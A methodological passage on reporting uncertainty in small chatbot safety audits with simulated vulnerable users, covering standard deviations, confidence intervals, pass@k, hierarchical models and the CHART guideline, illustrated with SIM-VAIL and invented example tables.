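Suppose an audit gives a chatbot's result with the manic user as "4.3 ± 1.9, n = 3". A reader cannot tell whether 1.9 describes the spread of the conversations or the uncertainty of their average. Nor is it clear whether the auditor held three new conversations or rescored one transcript three times. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know:

- how many replicates each cell had
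- what the auditor regenerated each time (the whole conversation, one reply or only the score)
- what the margin measures, and whether it covers only the tested profiles or similar users as well
- what the auditor counted (cells, conversations, turns or ratings)

Published audits often leave some of this out. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that the simulated users' realism averaged 8.15 ± 0.03 out of 10 according to the judge and 4.15 ± 0.95 out of 5 according to the doctors, without stating what either margin measures. The 0.95 must be the spread of individual ratings, because the standard error of an average of 488 ratings would be only about 0.04. The 0.03 is too small to be a spread, because whole-number scores that average 8.15 have a standard deviation of at least 0.36. A reader who takes the two margins for the same quantity will wrongly conclude that the doctors' average is much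 less certain than the judge's.

The result depends just as much on whether the auditor scores whole conversations or single replies. None of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations in SIM-VAIL can have scored above 3 as a whole. Yet when the team looked for conversations to branch, they found two of them with a reply that scored 7 or more, and left this chatbot out of the branching experiment because there were only two. The judge of single turns did not see the earlier conversation, which may explain the difference. An auditor who uses the overall score would therefore count no failures in the 90 conversations, while one who counts a single bad reply as a failure would count at least two.

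### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The standard deviation describes how much individual conversations differ. For the invented mania cell, with scores of 2, 3 and 8, it is 3.2 points. Holding more conversations gives a better estimate of this spread but does not tend to shrink it.

The standard error describes how much the average would vary if the auditor repeated the whole set of conversations. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of conversations, here 3.2 / √3 = 1.9, so it shrinks as the auditor adds conversations.

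A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the average of three scores, the margin is 4.30 standard errors on each side, so the interval runs from −3.7 to 12.3, which is wider than the 1-to-10 scale.

Many auditors multiply the standard error by 1.96 instead, which is correct only for large samples. The larger multiplier is needed because three scores give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, an interval based on three scores and a multiplier of 1.96 contains the true average only 81% of the time.

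The next table shows how uncertain the standard deviation is, also assuming a normal distribution.

| Conversations | 95% interval for the true standard deviation (multiples of the estimate) | 95% margin for the average (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | ± 2.48 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | ± 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | ± 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | ± 0.37 |

In the mania cell, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.7 points to 4.5, the largest value the scale allows. An auditor should therefore be cautious about calling one chatbot "more consistent" than another with a particular user. With three conversations per chatbot, the difference is statistically significant only if one standard deviation is more than six times the other.

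Bootstrapping does not solve the problem. It draws new samples at random from the observed scores, sometimes picking the same score more than once, and bases the interval on the spread of the samples' averages. With three different scores, 1 in 27 samples contains only the lowest score and 1 in 27 contains only the highest. Each share, about 3.7%, exceeds 2.5%, so the usual 95% bootstrap interval runs from the lowest observed score to the highest. If the true distribution is symmetrical, that range contains the true average only 75% of the time.

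### What to show for each cell

With three replicates, reporting all three scores is best. "2, 3, 8" takes no more room than "4.3 ± 3.2" and shows that two conversations went fairly well and one went badly. Scores of 1, 5 and 7 have the same average and nearly the same standard deviation, but would indicate a different problem with the chatbot. Listing the scores in run order also lets readers look for a steady rise or fall.

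*evalstats*, a software package for analysing AI tests, gives no statistics for fewer than 15 data points, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). An auditor could similarly report only raw scores for single cells and calculate intervals for averages over many profiles.

To calculate an error margin for a single cell's average, the auditor can pool the within-cell variance by averaging it over all the cells. In an audit the size of SIM-VAIL, the pooled standard deviation is accurate to about 6%, and pooling reduces the margin from 2.48 standard deviations to 1.13.

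Pooling works only if the cells vary by similar amounts, so the auditor should first plot each cell's standard deviation against its average. If the spread differs clearly between chatbots, pooling within each chatbot is safer.

Weilnhammer and colleagues describe several checks of their statistical model, but none directly compares the spread of different cells. They found that the model's average error was close to zero at every level of predicted risk, with a maximum deviation of 0.086 points. Even so, individual errors could be much larger in some cells than in others, because positive and negative errors cancel in an average.

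An auditor who reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) should give its type, the score it describes and a confidence interval. SIM-VAIL's ICC(1,1) of 0.75 has no published interval. If we treat the 270 cells as independent, the interval is about 0.70 to 0.79. A small audit can produce a similar ICC with a much wider interval. For example, the six invented cells at the end of this section have an ICC of 0.60, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.92.

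### Four ways to summarise safe and unsafe conversations

When each conversation is either safe or unsafe, an auditor can summarise the *k* replicates of a cell in several ways. The table shows what to expect from a chatbot that fails in 10% of conversations.

| Measure | 1 conversation | 3 conversations | 10 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of any failure | 10% | 27% | 65% |
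| Chance that all are safe | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| Chance that most are unsafe | 10% | 2.8% | 0.01% |

Unlike "any failure" and a majority vote, the mean failure rate does not depend on the number of replicates. An audit with ten replicates will find "any failure" in more than twice as many cells as an audit with three, even if both test the same chatbot. A majority vote has the opposite problem, because extra replicates make an occasional failure less likely to show up in the result.

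The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, addresses this choice in its best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide notes that how an evaluator combines repeated trials affects what the test measures. It suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. The guide mainly covers tests of ability and excludes adversarial testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An audit like SIM-VAIL involves both excluded types, so the advice is useful but was not written for such audits.

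"Any failure" is a reasonable worst-case measure for an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot can be relied on several times in a row. Reporting it alongside the mean also shows whether failures are concentrated. Suppose two chatbots both fail in 10% of conversations. If the first has a 10% failure rate with every profile, about 27% of its cells will contain at least one failure in three conversations. If the second always fails with a tenth of the profiles and never with the others, only 10% will.

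To compare audits of different sizes, an auditor can convert the larger one to the smaller number of replicates. If *c* of *n* conversations in a cell failed, the chance that three of them chosen at random include a failure is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, 3) / C(*n*, 3)

where C(*n*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three conversations from *n*. With one failure in ten, this is 1 − 84/120, or 30%. The auditor calculates this for every cell and averages the results. Going from three replicates to ten is not possible without assumptions about how failure rates differ between cells.

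The mean rate is usually the better choice for ranking chatbots. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) compares average success rates with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. On simulated data and four sets of competition mathematics problems, rankings based on averages became stable with fewer samples than rankings based on pass@k. Averages probably have the same advantage over "any failure", which is pass@k with failures in place of successes, though safety scores may behave differently from mathematics scores.

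### Intervals for small counts

An auditor should write "1 of 3" rather than "33%", because a percentage doesn't show how few conversations there were. The count also needs an interval, which with three conversations depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. The table shows 95% intervals for the failure rate.

| Unsafe conversations | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | Normal approximation |
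|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% | 0% to 56% | 0.6% to 60% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.8% to 91% | 6% to 79% | 7% to 81% | −20% to 87% |
| 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% | 21% to 94% | 19% to 93% | 13% to 120% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 44% to 100% | 40% to 99% | 100% to 100% |

With a two-sided interval, the exact upper limit for three safe conversations is 71%, because the interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The earlier calculation gave 63% because it allowed a 5% chance of error at one end.

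The normal approximation gives an interval of the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With three conversations, this interval extends below 0% or above 100% when the results are mixed, and has zero width when all three agree, implying complete certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the approximation on simulated data with known true rates. They generated thousands of data sets at each sample size of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 data points, the approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also performed badly in small samples.

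Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over exact ones, which they consider too wide. However, their main simulation spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, whereas auditors hope to find failure rates near zero. If a chatbot fails in 6% of conversations, three conversations will include at least one failure about 17% of the time, and the Wilson interval will then lie entirely above the true rate. The exact interval misses the true rate less than 2.5% of the time, so it is safer for a single cell in a safety audit, even though it is very wide. With larger samples, the methods give more similar intervals.

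These intervals all treat every conversation as independent, so none of them is right for an average over many profiles when the claim covers similar users. Miller advises evaluators to average the repeated answers to each question, then calculate the standard error from those averages. In an audit, that means one average per profile. The standard error also needs correcting when questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction fails when there are few groups, and that only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable intervals at every sample size they tested.

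### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates every cell in an audit together. It assumes that the cells differ but have something in common, so it draws each cell's noisy estimate towards the average, and it draws hardest where the data are weakest. In the simplest version, the estimate for a cell is

overall average + *w* × (cell average − overall average)

where *w* is the reliability of the cell's average, which for SIM-VAIL's three replicates is 0.90. If the overall average is 3.5 and a cell averages 8, the model estimates 3.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 7.6. With only one conversation, *w* would be 0.75 and the estimate 6.9.

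This helps most when an auditor wants to find the worst of many cells, because it corrects for cells that look bad only by chance. A more detailed model can pull a cell's estimate towards the value expected for its chatbot and vulnerability, rather than towards a single overall average.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of such models and free software for fitting them. It was designed at the UK AI Security Institute for tests that are too expensive to repeat often, including those with fewer than 20 data points. A conventional *t*-test requires the evaluator to average the repeats first, which discards information about how much they varied. A hierarchical model uses every score and estimates the variation at each level. SIM-VAIL, which shares two researchers with *HiBayES*, used conventional mixed-effects models instead.

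*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical modeling with three simpler methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of data. One test used different amounts of data to estimate how much extra reasoning helped AI agents. The hierarchical model's estimates were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as the bootstrap's.

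The US standards agency, NIST, reached a similar view in its 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues). NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and compared hierarchical models with simple averages. For claims about questions similar to those in the benchmark, hierarchical models gave narrower intervals around much the same averages. These narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which NIST advises evaluators to disclose. For claims about the benchmark's own questions, NIST found that the simplest method, which calculates a standard error from the differences between questions, gives intervals that are too wide.

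Those assumptions can hide a dangerous profile. Suppose the average failure rate in other cells is 5%, and a model gives that average as much weight as 20 conversations. If the chatbot then fails in all three of a cell's conversations, the modelled estimate for that cell is (20 × 0.05 + 3) / (20 + 3), or 17%. That is far too low if the profile really is an exception and the chatbot fails with it almost every time. An auditor who publishes only the modelled figures would then report a moderate risk for a profile that failed in every conversation tested.

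If the statistical model's assumptions were right, only about 2% of audits with 30 profiles would include at least one profile with which the chatbot failed three times out of three. Such a result suggests that the profile does not belong with the others. The auditor should then hold more conversations with it and, until those are done, print the raw count next to the modelled estimate.

The assumed average also affects decisions based on a threshold. Suppose a company will not release a chatbot whose failure rate exceeds 10%. A Bayesian model can estimate the probability that the rate is above that limit. After one failure in three conversations, that probability is 95% if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, but 34% given the knowledge from other cells described above. An auditor who reports such a probability should show how it changes under other reasonable assumptions.

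### What the CHART guideline covers

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), which covers studies of health advice from chatbots, is the closest thing to a reporting standard for this kind of study. The CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) contains 12 items with 39 subitems. To develop the list, the collaborative reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the questions or the number of chat sessions. It then surveyed 531 people, including clinicians, researchers and patients, and settled the list with a panel of 48.

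Several subitems apply to repeated conversations. Researchers should report whether they entered prompts into separate chat sessions, when and where they made the queries, all the chatbot's responses, and how they determined the sample size. The panel specified that the sample size includes the number of independent responses.

CHART does not require repeats. Its checklist calls for a description of statistical methods, "including any evaluation of reproducibility", so a study with one conversation per cell can comply in full. The accompanying diagram has spaces for the number of repeat queries, their dates and locations, the number of discrepancies, valid responses, and missing or invalid ones.

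The number of discrepancies has the same weakness as "any failure", since it tends to rise with the number of repeats. An auditor also has to define what counts as a discrepancy, such as a different score or a different safety verdict, because two ten-turn conversations will differ in wording.

The CHART guideline seems designed for simpler studies, in which a person types questions into a chatbot and experts mark the answers. It has no specific items for a simulated user, the temperature or the number of replicates per cell. The collaborative also stresses that CHART is a guide to reporting and not a test of quality, so a poorly designed audit can still report every item.

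### How SIM-VAIL reports its variation

SIM-VAIL does well on most of the relevant CHART items.

| CHART item | What Weilnhammer and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Route of access | API, through OpenRouter |
| Dates of queries | Not in the methods section |
| Separate chat sessions | Yes, with separate calls for each replicate |
| All chatbot responses | Yes, in public transcripts |
| Whether evaluators knew which chatbot they were rating | The 27 doctors did not |
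| How the team determined the sample size | No reason for choosing three replicates |
| Evaluation of reproducibility | ICCs for one replicate and for the mean of three |

The article's greatest strength is its open data. Anyone can download the transcripts and the scores for each conversation and turn, and use them to find what the article omits, including the three scores in each cell, the within-cell standard deviations and an interval for the ICC.

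The article also states clearly that, in the figure comparing chatbots, each chatbot's 95% interval is calculated from 30 cell averages, which appear as separate dots. This is sound because it does not treat three replicates of a profile as three different users. But because the dots are averages, a reader cannot see whether a cell that averages 4.3 had consistent scores or included one very bad conversation.

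The unit of analysis changes within another figure, which places the conversations on a map of different kinds of risk. The interval for one chatbot and one vulnerability is based on 18 individual conversations, while the chatbot comparison uses the same 18 as six cell averages. If the ICC within each vulnerability is about 0.59, as estimated earlier for a typical chatbot, using individual conversations makes the standard error about a third smaller than using cell averages. The captions state both numbers, so a careful reader can spot the change.

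In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the error bars are appropriate for claims about similar users, but the significance tests apply only to the 30 profiles. The paper labels both correctly but does not explain the difference. Weilnhammer and colleagues also repeated the main analysis with a method designed for ordered whole-number scores and reached the same conclusions.

The main text gives no interval for the difference between any two chatbots. Checking whether their error bars overlap is too strict a test of whether they differ, though both *Don't Pass@k* and Luettgau and colleagues use overlap as a guide. When two averages have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping only when the difference is about 41% larger than statistical significance requires. The test also doesn't account for both chatbots having talked to the same simulated users. An interval for the paired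 difference avoids both problems.

*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a much smaller study, shows how to report such a difference. Liu, Zheng and colleagues held 27 conversations of 12 turns each, using nine simulated users under three conditions. Regular reminders to stay grounded in facts lowered the score for confirming users' unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). Liu and colleagues based this interval on nine paired differences, not the 27 conversations, and listed the small number of users among the study's limits.

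The interval comes from a bootstrap, so it is probably too narrow. A *t*-interval would be about a quarter wider but still exclude zero. The study had only one conversation per user in each condition, so it cannot show whether an unusual result for one user would happen again.

### A model results table

The table below shows how an auditor could report an invented audit of two chatbots with three profiles. Scores are listed in run order, and a score of 7 or more counts as unsafe. The brackets contain exact 95% intervals for the failure rate.

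| Profile | Chatbot A: scores | Average | Unsafe | Chatbot B: scores | Average | Unsafe | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania, risky plan | 2, 3, 8 | 4.3 | 1 of 3 (0.8–91%) | 7, 8, 6 | 7.0 | 2 of 3 (9–99%) | 2.7 |
| Psychosis, distorted belief | 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 | 0 of 3 (0–71%) | 5, 7, 6 | 6.0 | 1 of 3 (0.8–91%) | 2.0 |
| Depression, reassurance | 2, 1, 2 | 1.7 | 0 of 3 (0–71%) | 2, 3, 2 | 2.3 | 0 of 3 (0–71%) | 0.7 |
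| All three | – | 3.3 | 1 of 9 (0.3–48%) | – | 5.1 | 3 of 9 (7–70%) | 1.8 |

Chatbot B scored 1.8 points worse on average, but the interval around this difference depends on the method.

| Method | Claim covers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled variance, assumed equal in all cells | These three profiles | 0.2 to 3.3 |
| Variance allowed to differ between cells | These three profiles | −0.3 to 3.9 |
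| Variation between the three paired differences | Similar users | −0.8 to 4.3 |

Only the first interval excludes zero, and it relies on the doubtful assumption that all six cells vary equally. Chatbot A's mania cell has a variance of 10.3, which is 74% of the total, while no other cell's variance exceeds 1. If the cells did vary equally, the largest share would exceed 62% only 5% of the time. The auditor should therefore report the second interval for these profiles and conclude that chatbot B may be worse, but that the audit is too small to confirm it.

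A methods paragraph for the table might read as follows.

> The team tested two chatbots with three profiles and held three conversations in each of the six cells. The simulated user and the chatbot generated every message anew at temperature 1, and no information passed between conversations. The team held one conversation per cell on each of 2, 9 and 16 November 2026, in random order. One judge model scored each complete transcript from 1 to 10 without knowing which chatbot it came from. The team decided in advance to count scores of 7 or more as unsafe. The main interval for the difference between chatbots applies only to these three profiles and allows the variance to differ between cells. The team started 19 conversations. One with chatbot B stopped at the fourth turn because of a server error, and the team replaced it the same day under a rule set in advance. The team chose three conversations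 per cell because of cost and did not calculate statistical power. All scores and transcripts, including the incomplete one, are public.

The sentence about the server error matters because runs do not always crash at random. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations are unsafe, and half of those crash because the chatbot's replies are unusually long. An auditor who drops the crashed runs finds ten unsafe conversations in 90, or 11% instead of 20%. It is more honest to report a range, from 10% if all ten missing conversations were safe to 20% if all were unsafe.

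The International Network also advises evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs and to keep the judge's records as well as the conversations. The following checklist covers the points a reader needs most:

- **Runs:** how many conversations the auditor planned, started, completed and analysed in each cell
- **Failed runs:** how many crashed, timed out, met a safety filter or received no valid score, and whether the auditor replaced them
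- **Exclusions:** every conversation left out, the reason, and whether the auditor set the rule before seeing the scores
- **Replicates:** what the auditor regenerated each time and how the conversations were kept apart
- **Conditions:** model versions, provider, temperature, dates and run order
- **Scores:** all results for each cell, with the definition of an unsafe conversation
- **Margins:** whether each one is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, what it counts and which users it covers
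- **Models:** the type and interval of any ICC, and the raw counts beside any modelled estimate
- **Records:** where readers can find the transcripts, the prompts and the judge's output
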